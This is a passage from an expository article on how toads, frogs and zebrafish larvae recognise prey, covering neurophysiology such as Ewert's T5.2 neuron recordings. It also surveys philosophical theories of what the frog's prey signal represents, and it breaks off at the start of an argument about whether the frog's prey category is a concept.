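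The T5.2 neuron's receptive field is roughly circular. Many cells in a monkey's visual cortex have long, narrow fields, each suited to a bar at one angle, and the cortex needs a great number of them to cover every angle at every place. The toad has no visual cortex and uses far fewer cells. A bar moving crosswise darkens a wide area all at once, while a bar moving lengthwise darkens a narrow track for longer. The cells can detect this difference in timing and width whichever way the bar moves, so the toad doesn't need separate cells for separate angles.

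### Recording from toads that can hunt

Ewert and colleagues had recorded from paralysed toads, so no one had seen a T5.2 neuron fire while a toad turned. The 1959 experiments had the same weakness. Ewert's group later implanted electrodes in toads that could move freely.

Researchers moved a 2.5 by 20 millimetre bar lengthwise through the receptive field of a toad's T5.2 neuron. The neuron's firing rose steeply, and just after it peaked, the toad began to turn towards the bar. The neuron kept firing moderately during the turn. Another toad's T5.2 neuron had its receptive field straight ahead, where a toad snaps without turning first. Its firing rose sharply and stopped the moment the toad snapped. When the bar moved crosswise, the neuron fired once or twice and the toad sat still.

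Sometimes a toad was not interested. The neuron then fired only weakly to the lengthwise bar, without the steep rise, and the toad did not turn. But it still fired more to the lengthwise bar than to the crosswise one. These recordings are perhaps the strongest evidence in the dispute with the Grüssers, who thought that the animal recognises an object through its own reaction, because the brain distinguished the two bars without any reaction.

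The group also put a second electrode in the pretectum on the same side and used it to destroy tissue there while they kept recording from the same T5.2 neuron. Before the lesion, the crosswise bar had hardly excited the neuron. Afterwards it produced a strong burst, and the toad turned towards the bar as though it were prey. The neuron's receptive field also grew, and the neuron began to fire even when there was nothing to see.

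Cutting the connections between pretectum and tectum has similar effects, as does injecting kainic acid, which kills cell bodies but spares passing fibres. The kainic acid result makes it unlikely that the electrode produced its effects just by damaging such fibres.

Toads with these lesions treat every moving object as prey and stop fleeing from large ones. They also snap at images that move only because they themselves have moved, misjudge distance, and bump into barriers they would normally walk round. Because the effects are so broad, the pretectum may just inhibit the whole tectum so that only the strongest signals get through, and losing this inhibition may be enough to ruin the toad's discrimination. Two findings favour Ewert's interpretation, however. The TH3 neurons respond most to exactly the objects that the T5.2 neurons ignore, and researchers have traced the TH3 neurons' connections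 to the tectum.

Ewert also found that a weak electric current in the layer of the tectum that contains T5.2 neurons makes a toad turn or snap with nothing in front of it. Stimulating a point in the tectum's map makes the toad turn towards the matching point in the scene, and stimulating the region that corresponds to the area just in front of the mouth makes it snap. Cells in that region send their fibres towards the groups of nerve cells that drive the jaw and tongue. Current in the pretectum produces avoidance or escape instead.

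A current also excites neighbouring cells and fibres, so stimulation can't show that T5.2 neurons alone are sufficient. Ewert thinks they aren't, and that small groups of them act together with other types of cell that signal the object's location and distance. Stimulating the striatum, a structure in the forebrain, does nothing when no prey is in sight, but it makes an inattentive toad respond to prey it would otherwise have ignored. Toads with a damaged striatum ignore prey altogether. The striatum therefore seems to influence whether a toad acts on what it sees.

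### Real size and apparent size

Hunting toads respond to an object's actual size over a range of distances, but a cell that responds only to visual angle can't distinguish a near fly from a distant crow. A square 2.5 millimetres wide at 70 millimetres from the eye covers 2°, and so does one nearly 9 millimetres wide at 250 millimetres. In the paralysed toads that Ewert and colleagues studied, the tectal cells responded according to visual angle, just as the retinal cells did. In 1978 they acknowledged that they had no measurements to explain how toads respond to actual size.

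In the recordings from freely moving toads, the experimenters moved squares of different sizes around the toad at different distances. The retinal cells still responded according to visual angle, but the tectal cells now responded according to real size. The toad needs only one eye to judge real size. Ewert suggests it may judge distance by how much more near things shift than far things when its head moves, or by the effort of focusing the lens. A paralysed toad can't move its head, which may be why nobody had seen the effect before.

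This finding gives some support to the word "accessible" in the 1959 phrase "an accessible bug", though in the tectum rather than the eye. The brain combines the retinal signal with information about distance, and the result depends on a property of the object itself. The effect holds only over a certain range of distances.

### Prey detectors, not worm detectors

Ewert calls T5.2 neurons prey detectors rather than worm detectors, although a worm-shaped bar is their best stimulus. Like toads, the neurons respond most strongly to worm-like objects but also respond to others. He chose the name because their firing measures the probability that an object belongs to the toad's prey category, whose limits he had already mapped by counting turns. He considers the key stimulus to be a relation between two lengths, which beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes all satisfy.

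This is a better argument than the 1959 group had for "bug perceivers", because Ewert measured both what toads hunt and what the cells respond to, and found that the two agree. But he defined "prey" as whatever the toad turns towards, which includes cardboard. His "probability" is the probability that a toad will treat an object as prey, estimated from the number of turns. He did not measure how often such objects are edible. The name "prey detector" therefore leaves open whether the signal stands for food.

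What a toad treats as prey also varies with hunger, season and time of day, and experience can change it. T5.2 neurons respond very weakly in toads that have just eaten their fill, and in hungry toads during the mating season, when toads don't feed.

The brain also preserves some differences between kinds of prey. Some frogs flick the tongue out fully at small, compact objects, but seize long, worm-like ones with the jaws and extend the tongue only partway. A fly and a worm are both prey to such a frog, but its brain must have some signal that differs between them when it chooses how to strike.

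### The case for separate channels

In 1994 Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who worked on salamanders, proposed that the tectum keeps the retina's signals separate rather than mixing them. In their view, each of three types of retinal cell governs its own type of tectal cell. One type of tectal cell deals with an object's size and contrast, another with movement, and the third with the general level of light. Each type sends its own fibres down to the hindbrain, and the three kinds of information come together only there.

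Their evidence was mainly anatomical. They stimulated the optic nerve, recorded from inside single tectal cells and filled those cells with a dye that showed their shape. They found cells of three shapes, whose fibres left the tectum by three routes, one crossing to the other side of the brain and two staying on the same side. The cells' branches lay in three layers, where the fibres of three types of retinal cell were thought to end.

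If Dicke and Roth are right, no tectal cell groups a beetle and a worm together as prey, because none has all the information needed to do so. The grouping would happen in the hindbrain, near the circuits that produce the movements. This would be closer to the Grüssers' view that the frog does the same thing to both objects without first sorting them.

Ewert replied in 1997 that different retinal fibres end in overlapping layers, and that many tectal cells have branches in several layers, so they can receive several kinds of retinal signal. In toads, at least seven types of tectal cell send fibres to the hindbrain, more than twice as many as Dicke and Roth's scheme allows, and all of these cells carry combined information about size, contrast and movement. The scheme also leaves out the pretectum, although damage there abolishes a toad's ability to tell a worm from an antiworm.

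The lesion result is hard to explain in toads if a single type of retinal cell dominates the T5.2 neuron. Destroying tissue in the pretectum should not then change which bars the neuron prefers, but it does. Salamanders could be different, and Dicke and Roth's mistake may have been to extend their scheme to all amphibians. Even that is uncertain, because a 1983 study by Thomas Finkenstädt and Ewert combined stimulation, lesions and recording in the fire salamander. Its title, listed in *Original Papers on Toad Vision*, a bibliography of Ewert's group, already attributes pattern discrimination to "interactions of neural networks". Ewert conceded that some signals may travel more or less separately where speed matters more than accuracy. For instance, the dimming detectors may have a fast route to the hindbrain that makes the animal startle at a shadow.

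### Differences between species

The "frog" that philosophers discuss combines findings from different species. Lettvin and colleagues recorded from leopard frogs, while the bar and lesion experiments and most of the T5.2 recordings used common toads. According to Ewert, every land-living frog and toad tested distinguishes lengthwise from crosswise bars to some degree, but the common toad does so most clearly and the water frog (*Rana esculenta*) least. He thinks his choice of animal partly explains why he found prey-selective cells when the Grüssers had not. The bibliography also lists a 1981 study of cells that analyse the shape of prey in the grass frog (*Rana temporaria*), so researchers have not studied only toads. Still, the evidence does not support a strong claim about T5.2 neurons in "the frog".

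Toads do not have to learn to tell prey from other moving things. Their tadpoles, which eat plants, don't make this distinction, but young toads do as soon as they have metamorphosed and moved onto land, before they have caught anything. They get better at it as they grow.

### How a young zebrafish finds its prey

Much of the recent work on prey recognition uses zebrafish larvae. They are transparent, so researchers can watch thousands of brain cells at once while a larva hunts *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism.

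Findings in zebrafish partly revive the idea of a bug detector in the retina. Semmelhack, Donovan and colleagues (2014), in *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, held larvae in a gel with their tails free and showed them moving white dots. The larvae made hunting movements most often when the dot was 3° wide and moved at 90° a second, and far less often when it was 10° wide. The researchers then looked at the areas where fibres from the retina end. A small area in the pretectum called AF7 responded to the most effective dot, and seven other areas did not. The fibres in AF7 responded most strongly to nearly the same sizes and speeds as the fish did, and they also responded to live paramecia.

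When Semmelhack and colleagues destroyed these endings with a laser, the larvae spent only 40% as much time hunting as before, while the same damage to a neighbouring area had no such effect. The larvae that still hunted may have kept some of the fibres, or other inputs may also drive hunting. So some of this animal's retinal cells are tuned to prey and matter for hunting, but the tuning is to size and speed, and a dot on a screen also excites them.

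The pretectum appears to play opposite roles in the toad and the fish. In the toad, it inhibits the tectum and holds back responses to things that aren't prey. In the model that Semmelhack and colleagues propose for the fish, it excites the tectum when prey is present, though they did not yet know whether the cells that run from AF7 to the tectum were excitatory. They suggest that the two systems may differ because the toad's selects long objects and the fish's selects small round ones.

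In *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019) later used light to activate single neurons in the fish's pretectum, and found that activating just one could start a sustained hunt with no prey in the water. *Subsets of extraocular motoneurons produce kinematically distinct saccades during hunting and exploration* (2025) traces the connections of pretectal neurons near AF7 to the circuits that turn the eyes inwards, which is how every hunt begins.

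These cells do not seem to be prey detectors, however. Wang and Baier (2025), in *Eat, flee, freeze*, note that the neurons that drive hunting are "notably unresponsive to visual prey stimuli". Other pretectal cells do respond when a paramecium comes near, and *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* describes those as prey detectors. In the toad, the T5.2 neuron responds most strongly to prey and also fires just before the strike, so it is hard to tell whether its activity is part of seeing the prey or of acting on it. In the fish, different cells may detect prey and drive the hunt.

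Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *The visuomotor transformations underlying target-directed behavior*, looked for this division across most of the brain in seven larvae. They showed the larvae a dot 4° wide, which makes them hunt; a disc 15° wide that sweeps past, which makes them freeze; and a rapidly expanding disc, which makes them flee. Some cells responded every time a stimulus appeared, whatever the larva did. Most of these were in the tectum, and many responded to both the small dot and the sweeping disc. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these cells may encode where an object is more than what it is. The corresponding cells in the pretectum were more selective for the dot.

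Another set of cells became active mainly when the larva hunted, froze or fled. In the tectum, these cells were largely separate for each behaviour, and only three belonged to both the hunting and the freezing groups. Zhao and colleagues favour a model in which the pretectum identifies the prey and signals the tectum, which aims the movement. Their evidence is correlational, so they leave open where the fish makes its decision. Zhu and Goodhill (2023), in *From perception to behavior*, had judged it likely that the tectum and AF7 together determine whether something is prey. *Prey capture strategies relate to prey position in the scale-eating cichlid*, from July 2026, describes the zebrafish pathway similarly, with cells at AF7 starting the hunt and another midbrain structure, the nucleus isthmi, keeping it going.

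Semmelhack's group and Zhao's both used round stimuli, so their experiments don't show whether a zebrafish larva would also hunt a bar that moves lengthwise and ignore the same bar when it moves crosswise.

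## Prey, fly or small moving thing: what the signal stands for

Ewert could call the T5.2 neuron a prey detector without deciding whether its firing stands for prey, for food or just for a certain shape in motion. Philosophers have argued over that question since the 1980s, usually with a frog and a fly as their example. They use "the signal" to mean whatever brain state makes the animal snap. The best candidate in toads is T5.2 firing. Researchers are less certain which cells matter in frogs, but few of the arguments depend on this.

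### Breadth and error

A frog's signal occurs when a fly, a beetle, a worm or a lead pellet goes by. This could be because the signal stands for a broad category, or because the frog sometimes makes a mistake. Someone who thinks "cat" on seeing a Siamese, and again on seeing a tabby, has made no mistake, because both are cats. Thinking "cat" on seeing a small fox would be a mistake.

If the frog's signal stands for prey, it is correct when the frog responds to a fly or a beetle and mistaken when the frog responds to a pellet. If it stands for flies, the response to the beetle is also a mistake. If it stands for small moving things, all three responses are correct. We therefore can't work out what the signal stands for by counting the frog's mistakes, because which responses are mistakes depends on what the signal stands for.

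The signal's content also can't simply be whatever causes the signal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this crude causal theory makes error impossible. If a small fox causes someone to think "cat", the theory implies that the thought meant "cat or small fox" and was therefore true. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement with "or" in it. On this theory, the frog's signal would mean "fly or beetle or worm or pellet or anything else that sets it off".

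### Why prey and not flies

A fly and a beetle produce the same state in the frog's brain, which leads to the same response, and the frog gets a meal either way. For the signal to stand for flies in particular, something would have to tie it more closely to flies than to beetles. Neither its causes nor the frog's response does this, and neither does its evolutionary history, since beetles and worms fed the frog's ancestors just as flies did.

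The signal does not identify a species. In toads it depends on how a shape is oriented relative to its movement, and beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes all meet that condition. "Fly" covers a whole order of insects, the Diptera, so the case that the signal stands for a single species, such as the housefly, is even weaker than the case that it stands for flies.

Philosophers often talk about flies, partly because Fodor imagined, for simplicity, a frog that eats nothing else. For that frog, "fly" and "prey" apply to the same animals, so there is no need to choose between them. Some real frogs strike differently at worms and flies, but this reflects a difference in shape, and we would expect them to strike at a long, thin insect larva as they do at a worm.

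The proposal that the signal stands for a list of species is harder to dismiss. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses dragonflies, which catch their prey on about 95% of attempts and have neurons that respond only when a target about 1° to 2° wide moves in a particular direction. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, Artiga argues, these neurons would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains why the target is also small, winged and nutritious, while being small doesn't explain being nutritious. But dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. He concludes that the neurons represent something like "an aphid or a mosquito or a leafhopper" and so on, for which "bug" is a fair approximation. Applied to frogs, the same argument would give a longer list.

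Whether the signal stands for "prey" in general or for a list of the species an animal's ancestors ate matters when the animal meets a new food. Bullfrogs on Vancouver Island live outside their native range and presumably eat some species their ancestors never ate. If the signal stood for the list, a bullfrog that caught one of these new species would have made a mistake, even though it got a good meal. Reading the signal as "prey" avoids this odd result.

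In *Other Games in Other Towns*, Lazo (2024) makes novelty of this kind his main objection to theories based only on the past. Ecologists want to explain how populations cope with new conditions, so he proposes a second notion of function, a trait's contribution to a population's ability to live where it now lives. He thinks biologists need both notions, and that a frog's signal can therefore have more than one type of content.

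Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, gives a different reason for distrusting lists. Nobody supposes that a frog reasons from "a fly or a beetle" and "not a fly" to "a beetle". So the word "or" is part of our English description and corresponds to nothing in the signal, even when the description covers the right animals.

### Two hundred firings

An invented example shows how far a signal's reliability can settle what it stands for. Suppose a frog's signal occurs 200 times: 80 times for flies, 60 for beetles, 50 for worms and spiders, and 10 for drifting seeds. The frog catches whatever it snaps at, and each animal provides one meal, while seeds provide none.

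| What the signal might stand for | Correct firings | Share correct | Average meals per correct firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 80 of 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Prey | 190 of 200 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Small moving thing | 200 of 200 | 100% | 0.95 |

The share correct is P(C | S), the probability that condition C holds given that signal S occurs. The last column gives the value of a correct signal to the frog.

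"Prey" matches "fly" on value and is far more reliable, so no weighting of value and reliability could make "fly" the better choice. Choosing between "prey" and "small moving thing" does involve a trade-off, because a more demanding content makes a true signal worth more but makes the signal less likely to be true. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) credits this observation to Manolo Martínez.

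Reliability is thus a reason to reject the species as the signal's content, but it is not enough to establish "prey" instead. If we always preferred the more reliable content, we would choose "small moving thing" over "prey". We would then have no reason to prefer "small moving thing" to a certain pattern of light on the frog's retina, which was also present on all 200 occasions.

A signal's low reliability doesn't by itself rule out a proposed meaning, either. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines monkeys that give their eagle alarm for clouds and aeroplanes far more often than for eagles. A false alarm only makes them glance upwards, while a missed eagle could kill one of them, so the monkeys benefit from raising the alarm readily, and the call can still mean "eagle". By this reasoning, a signal that was right only 40% of the time could mean "fly" if flies were the only things that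 did the frog any good. The better argument against "fly" is that the other 110 animals were also food.

### Functions, and Fodor's challenge

Most philosophers who write about the frog try to settle what the signal stands for by asking what it is for. Theories on which content depends on biological function are called teleosemantic. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function. A damaged heart that no longer pumps still has that function. If the frog's signal also has a function, it can fail to perform it, and this makes error possible.

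Fred Dretske tried to explain misrepresentation by distinguishing what a signal indicates from what it has the function of indicating. In his terms, a signal indicates a condition only if, given the right background circumstances, it never occurs without that condition. Indication therefore can't be wrong, but a signal can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. In 1986 he tested the idea with the example of ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them.

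This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly even next to the bar magnet. Dretske could find nothing in such a simple system's function to settle which it was. He proposed that an animal's states have determinate content only if the animal can learn indefinitely many new signs of the same thing, and so acquire its use of the signal through conditioning. Taken strictly, this would leave a young toad's signal without determinate content, because toads prefer worm-like shapes before they have caught anything. Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988.

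Fodor turned the same difficulty into a challenge to every theory of this type. Suppose that all the flies in a pond are small, dark moving things and all the small, dark moving things there are flies. A frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, so natural selection could not have favoured either description over the other. Allen's version has an ancestral frog and a modern descendant with identical signals. The descendant is the first of her line to meet an air-gun pellet. In the ancestor's pond, a frog whose signal meant "food" would have snapped at and eaten the same things as a frog whose signal meant "food or pellet".

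Allen points out that pellets are a distraction, because ancestral frogs almost certainly snapped at other things that did them no good. In the invented example, these are the drifting seeds. Once a pond contains seeds, "small moving thing" and "food" no longer cover the same objects, so Fodor's perfect match fails.

Even then, a second difficulty remains, because every step in a chain of effects belongs in a full account of why the frog's visual system spread. Ancestral frogs responded to small moving things and so caught prey, which gave them food, which let them survive and breed. Karen Neander calls the possible contents near the start of this chain "low" and those near the end "high", and her rivals mostly disagree with her about where along the chain the signal's content lies.

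### Small, dark and moving

Neander is the best-known defender of low content. She argues that natural selection can only have favoured responses that ancestral frogs actually made. Their eyes responded to size, darkness and movement, so a lead pellet and a food pellet that looked the same would have affected them alike. Selection therefore never favoured a response to nutrition as such. On her theory the signal stands for something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things.

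Neander also thinks that the science of vision needs this content. To learn how a toad's brain tells one bar from another, a researcher has to know which features its cells respond to. "Toad food" describes those features poorly, since food that doesn't move in a worm-like way won't activate the cells. Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, considers Neander's chapter on toads good enough to end the argument among teleosemanticists. On Neander's account, T5.2 neurons represent a moving worm-like stimulus at a particular place.

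Egan doubts that this helps teleosemantics, though. Physiologists learned what the cells respond to by recording from them, and only then could anyone work out what selection had favoured them for. In her view, evolution plays no part in explaining how the toad sees. She thinks the word "represents" adds little either, and is mainly a convenient way to describe what makes the cells fire.

In 2012, Peter Schulte reached a conclusion like Neander's. He proposed testing theories of content against the best scientific explanations of what animals do, and for frogs he relied on the work of the physiologist David Ingle. He argued that "frog food" fails this test because it leaves out being small, dark and moving, which the explanations need, and includes being food, which they don't need.

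If the signal has low content, standing only for something small, dark and moving, the frog makes fewer mistakes than most people expect. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is right, because the pellet fits that description. Neander accepts this, since the frog's visual system is working as it should. On her view, errors occur in damaged animals, such as a frog with a brain lesion that tries to catch the experimenter's hand or its own legs. Papineau rejects her assumption that a trait in a healthy animal can't fail merely because the surroundings are unhelpful. He notes in another context that sperm are for fertilising eggs, even though nearly all of them die without doing so. Similarly, a healthy frog could be wrong about a flying speck of mud.

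Neander's theory also has to explain why the signal doesn't stand for the light on the retina, which causes it more directly than the fly does. She argues that the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Ewert's recordings from freely moving toads fit this quite well, since the tectal cells tracked an object's real size rather than the size of its image. But frogs also respond to small moving things as a means of catching prey, so the same reasoning could imply that the signal stands for prey, a conclusion Neander rejects. She can avoid it only by insisting that being prey has no effect on the frog's eye.

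### Food for frogs

Ruth Millikan pays more attention to how the frog uses the signal. A mechanism in the eye and brain produces the signal, and another, which moves the head and tongue, "consumes" it. On her account, when ancestral frogs benefited from the signal, its content is the condition that had to hold for the consuming mechanism to do its job in the usual way. That job is to feed the frog, which was possible only when food was there. Millikan described the condition in 1990 as the presence of "an edible bug", and in 1991 as "frog food". Carolyn Price prefers "nutritious objects". Nicholas Shea's theory differs from Millikan's in several ways, but he also includes being nutritious in what the frog represents.

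On this view the frog is wrong when it snaps at pellets and seeds, because it gains nothing by catching them. The content also explains why snapping is appropriate, and Price thinks that explaining this is the point of ascribing content. The view rules out the pattern of light on the retina as the content, because the light doesn't nourish the frog. Oxygen and gravity also had to be present whenever an ancestral frog benefited from a snap, but they are present whether or not the signal occurs, so Millikan's interpreters can leave them out of the content.

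The other conditions for a safe meal are harder to leave out of the signal's content. An infected fly may kill the frog, and so may a crow standing nearby. If the content includes everything that had to be true for the frog to benefit, the signal should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Neander made the same objection using hoverflies. Male hoverflies chase females, but a chase left descendants only if the male caught a fertile female that lived long enough to lay eggs. Neander argued that, by Millikan's rule, the male's signal would stand for a fertile female that no predator is about to eat, so he would misrepresent any infertile female he chased.

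Millikan replied that the male's eye would have to be sensitive to signs of fertility, and that no such signs reach it. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, doesn't think this reply works, because Millikan uses "sensitive" to mean only that the signal correlates with the condition. The male's signal does correlate with fertility, since the thing he chases is more likely to be a fertile female than a randomly chosen speck would be. Martínez has worked out probabilities of this kind in detail. If Millikan instead required fertility itself to affect the male's eye, she would have to give up nutrition in the frog's case too, since nutrition doesn't affect the frog's eye.

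Papineau tries to keep the emphasis on how the signal is used while stopping early in the chain of its effects. A heart helps to circulate oxygen, but if the oxygen doesn't arrive, the lungs may be at fault, so the function specific to the heart is pumping. Similarly, the system that turns the frog's head and flicks its tongue has done its job once it has caught an insect. If the insect then goes undigested, the fault is in the stomach. Papineau concludes that the signal stands for a flying insect in a certain direction. He had earlier thought that the content was indeterminate, but changed his mind because of the idea of specific functions, which he took from Neander.

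Bergman asks why the catching system's job isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, given that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison. That last claim isn't quite right about real frogs, because the pond frogs that rejected bombardier beetles did so by touch or taste. This second check strengthens Papineau's case for leaving poison out of the visual signal. Papineau's word "flying" is harder to defend, since frogs also catch worms and spiders. His reasoning, applied to a frog's real diet, would give something closer to "prey within reach".

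In 2023 Millikan went further and suggested that the signal may represent only an opportunity for "catching and swallowing", rather than food, a fly or a small moving thing, because nothing in the frog uses information about what the thing is. Withrington doubts that she meant the signal to be correct for every pellet a frog can swallow. If she did, her theory no longer treats the signal as mistaken when a pellet triggers it, though explaining such errors was one of the theory's strengths.

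### The kimus

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to show what goes wrong when benefit alone fixes the content of a brain state. Kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. The mutants enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutants escape them, and the mutation spreads only for this reason.

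Since the state spread because it kept kimus away from snorfs, Millikan's theory implies that it represents a place free of snorfs. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf, might not recognise one at close range, and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. All the kimu's behaviour suggests that the state represents red.

Millikan accepts the result and sees no problem in it. She argues that we have to distinguish the property an animal represents from the property that causes the representation, because otherwise no animal could represent food by sight. Price adds that avoiding snorfs is a much better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Papineau thinks that Pietroski's readers imagine more than the story contains. If the kimus also used the same state to find apples and avoid blood, it might well represent red. But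 if the state only ever takes them away from snorfs, "free of snorfs" seems to Papineau a natural enough description of what it represents.

On both Neander's theory and Withrington's, the content is "red". Withrington adds that real animals resemble the kimus. Many species avoid predators by living where predators are scarce, and the biologists who study this deny that the animals are recognising predators or their absence.

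This reply may not carry over to the frog. If a kimu represents only red because it responds only to red, then a frog should represent only size and movement, which would favour "small moving thing". But the absence of snorfs doesn't make the hilltop red, whereas a living fly does cause the movement that the frog sees. Withrington builds his own theory on this difference. He says that if a special red grass made the hilltop red, the kimus' state would represent the grass.

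### Prey animals

In *Frogs recognize prey*, Withrington (2024) defended the view that the signal stands for prey animals. On his theory, the signal's content must be something that had to be present for the frog to benefit, as Millikan thought, and it must also have been among the causes of the signal when frogs did benefit, as Neander thought. Several conditions usually meet both requirements, and he chooses the one nearest the benefit as the content. He later extended the theory to the signals that animals send one another.

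In Fodor's simplified pond there are four candidates for what the signal stands for: a small moving image on the retina, a small moving object, a fly, and something nutritious. Being nutritious is closest to the benefit, but it doesn't cause the signal. The fly is next closest, and it does cause the signal, because a living fly produces the moving image by moving itself. The content is therefore "fly". For an animal that eats many species, Withrington follows Artiga and accepts a list, with "prey" as a convenient summary. On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a dangled scrap of meat is right, because the meat is food, but on Withrington's it has mistaken the meat for a live animal.

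Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, provide a parallel. Withrington describes a call that they give when they see insects but never when they see fruit. Marmosets that hear it search for insects where they have found them before, even if none are there now. The researchers who studied the call wrote that it signals insect food. They mentioned that insects are an important source of protein only to explain why marmosets have such a call, and nobody suggests that it means "protein". The case helps separate what a signal means from why it evolved. However, the evidence about the call's meaning is much richer than anything we have for the frog, because listeners respond in a way that suits insects in particular.

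Withrington's use of causes is open to question. As evidence that nutrition doesn't set off the signal, he cites the claim by Lettvin and his colleagues that a frog will starve next to food that doesn't move. But the frog would presumably also ignore a live fly that kept still, so the example counts equally against the idea that it responds to flies as flies. Withrington can answer that the fly did move on the occasions that mattered for evolution, and that its own body produced the movement. But the muscles that moved the fly also fed the frog. To count the fly as a cause but not its food value, we have to say that the muscles caused the signal by contracting and not by being nutritious. This distinction is reasonable, but Neander can also use it to say that the fly caused the signal by being small and moving and not by being a fly.

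### What Ewert and Ingle meant by prey

Neander relies on Ewert's experiments and Schulte on Ingle's, but Withrington thinks both misread the scientists. He notes that Ingle described his subject in 1976 as the mechanisms "by which food is recognized", and immediately explained that this concerned "the discrimination of appropriate prey". Ewert wrote in 1980 of a toad that interprets an artificial stimulus "as a prey animal". Withrington concludes that the toad recognises a prey animal by its smallness and movement, and that nutrition is why this ability evolved.

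He is right that the wording of these passages doesn't support the idea that Ewert and Ingle had replaced prey recognition with the recognition of small moving things. But the wording may be weaker evidence than he thinks. Ewert counted as prey whatever a toad turned towards, so a toad that hunts a strip of cardboard has classified it correctly, which is closer to Neander's view than it sounds. The phrase "as a prey animal" is harder to read this way, since a strip of cardboard is not an animal. Millikan, however, could quote Ingle's word "food". Probably neither scientist chose his words with this dispute in mind.

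Ewert's experiments can't settle what the firing of the toad's cells stands for, because the results would have been the same whether it stood for a worm-like shape or for prey that the toad recognises by such a shape. Everyone in the dispute accepts his findings about which features control the cells and the behaviour, and those findings support Neander's account of how the toad's visual system works.

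Collier (2018) suggests in *Seeing Past Causes* that the two sides are explaining different things. The content "wormy" explains how the visual system gets from the retina to the firing of a T5.2 neuron. It covers, for instance, the foul-tasting red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which makes the neurons fire and which toads try to catch, though Collier doesn't count it as prey. The content "prey" explains why the toad snaps, since snapping is appropriate only if there is prey to catch. Collier therefore gives the signal both contents, and quotes Ewert's 2004 remark that prey is "implicit" in the features prey animals share. Withrington allows that scientists might ascribe further contents to explain the details of visual processing, so he may be closer to Neander than their language suggests.

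Allen argues that we can't choose the right English gloss for a frog's signal without already assuming some theory of content, so he would not expect quotations to decide the question. He thinks the theories should be judged by how useful they are in the behavioural sciences. He also says the frog is a poor test case, because scientists don't disagree about how to word its signals and don't use the wordings for anything in particular.

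### More than one answer

Fodor meant the lack of a determinate answer as an objection to teleosemantics, but others have accepted it as a fact about frogs. Daniel Dennett thought it harmless in such simple cases. Bergman compares it to the vagueness of "bald", which is a useful word even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. He also argues that philosophers can't agree on which answer a good theory should give for the frog, and that the best explanation is that no single answer is correct.

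This argument is rather weak by itself, since philosophers disagree about many things that presumably have answers. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, offers a better one. He lists three things we expect content to do: set a standard that the signal can fail to meet, explain the behaviour that follows, and match the information the signal carries. He argues that a theory that allows several contents can still meet all three expectations, so we don't have to choose one. He also concludes that the frog's indeterminacy is probably not the same kind of thing as vagueness.

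Artiga worries that the indeterminacy would also affect many unconscious states in human brains, since they are no more sophisticated than the frog's signal. Bergman answers, in the earlier paper, that people's beliefs take part in inferences, which narrow down what the beliefs are about. If he is right, a frog that used its signal in more ways might have a signal with more definite content. Nicholas Agar tried to avoid choosing between the candidate contents by combining them into "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga objects that the same reasoning would force us to add "non-poisoned" and "good for the frog's fitness", and no scientist describes prey recognition like that.

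A living fly or an edible beetle is a small moving thing, prey and food, so the signal is correct whichever of these it stands for. If the signal occurred with nothing in front of the frog, it would be wrong on every reading. The readings differ only for objects that fit some of these descriptions but not others, such as meat on a string.

The table shows how each view classifies five small, dark, moving objects. The beetle is edible, and the poisonous insect belongs to a species that never nourished the frog's ancestors. Withrington would count a poisoned individual of an edible species as prey, but Millikan would still not count it as food.

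| View of what the signal stands for | Live fly | Beetle | Dangled meat | Pellet | Poisonous insect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake, unless it is a fly |
| Small moving thing (Neander, Schulte) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Frog food (Millikan, Price) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Flying insect (Papineau) | Correct | Correct if it is flying | Mistake | Mistake | Correct if it is flying |
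| Prey animal (Withrington) | Correct | Correct | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Shape and prey together (Collier) | Correct on both | Correct on both | Right about shape, wrong about prey | Right about shape, wrong about prey | Right about shape, wrong about prey |
| No single answer (Bergman) | Correct | Correct | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

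## The case that the prey category is a concept

In *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems*, the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson writes that the frog "has a concept, but not of a fly," because it can't distinguish flies from similar objects and doesn't need to. Similarly, he says that fiddler crabs, which run from anything taller than themselves, have a concept of "something taller than me" but not of a predator. In his view, people who deny the frog a concept because it confuses flies with other things are judging it by human categories.

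Gershenson reaches this conclusion easily because he defines a concept as a generalisation of perceptions or of other concepts. He acknowledges that philosophers usually mean something else, and in *Adaptive Development of Koncepts in Virtual Animats* he spells the word with a "k" to avoid confusion. Readers who think a concept requires more than this will need a stronger argument that the frog has one.

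### The sorting argument

A stronger argument starts from what concepts are for:

1. The frog's brain treats unlike things, such as flies, beetles and worms, as one kind.
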